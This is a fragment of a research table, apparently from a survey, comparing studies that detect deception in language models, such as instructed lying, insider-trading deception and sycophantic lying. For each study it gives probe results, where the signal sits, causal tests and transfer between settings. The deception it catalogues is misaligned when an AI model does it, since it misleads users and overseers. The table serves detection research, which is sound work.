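| Luikham: instructed and unprompted lying | Yes | In part, in responses; almost none at the end of the prompt | Yes, but uneven for fabrication | Untested |
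| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues: ordered deception and insider trading | Yes, though both may be role-play | In part | Untested | Untested |
| Natarajan and colleagues: types of ordered deception | Yes | In part | Untested | Untested |
| Merrill and Srivastava: five unprompted settings | Weak (AUROC 0.65 to 0.71 from activations) | Little direct evidence | Yes, modest | Same heads matter, but no swap between settings |
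| Pandey: a user's false claim and a false statement | Yes | In part | One way only in Mistral before further training | Plausible for "this is false", not shown for deceiving |
| Al Zami and colleagues: deceptive roles and denial of knowledge | Weak once the wording matches | Little evidence | Untested | Untested |
| Ying and colleagues: ordinary falsehood and sycophantic lying | Yes | Little evidence | Untested | Untested |
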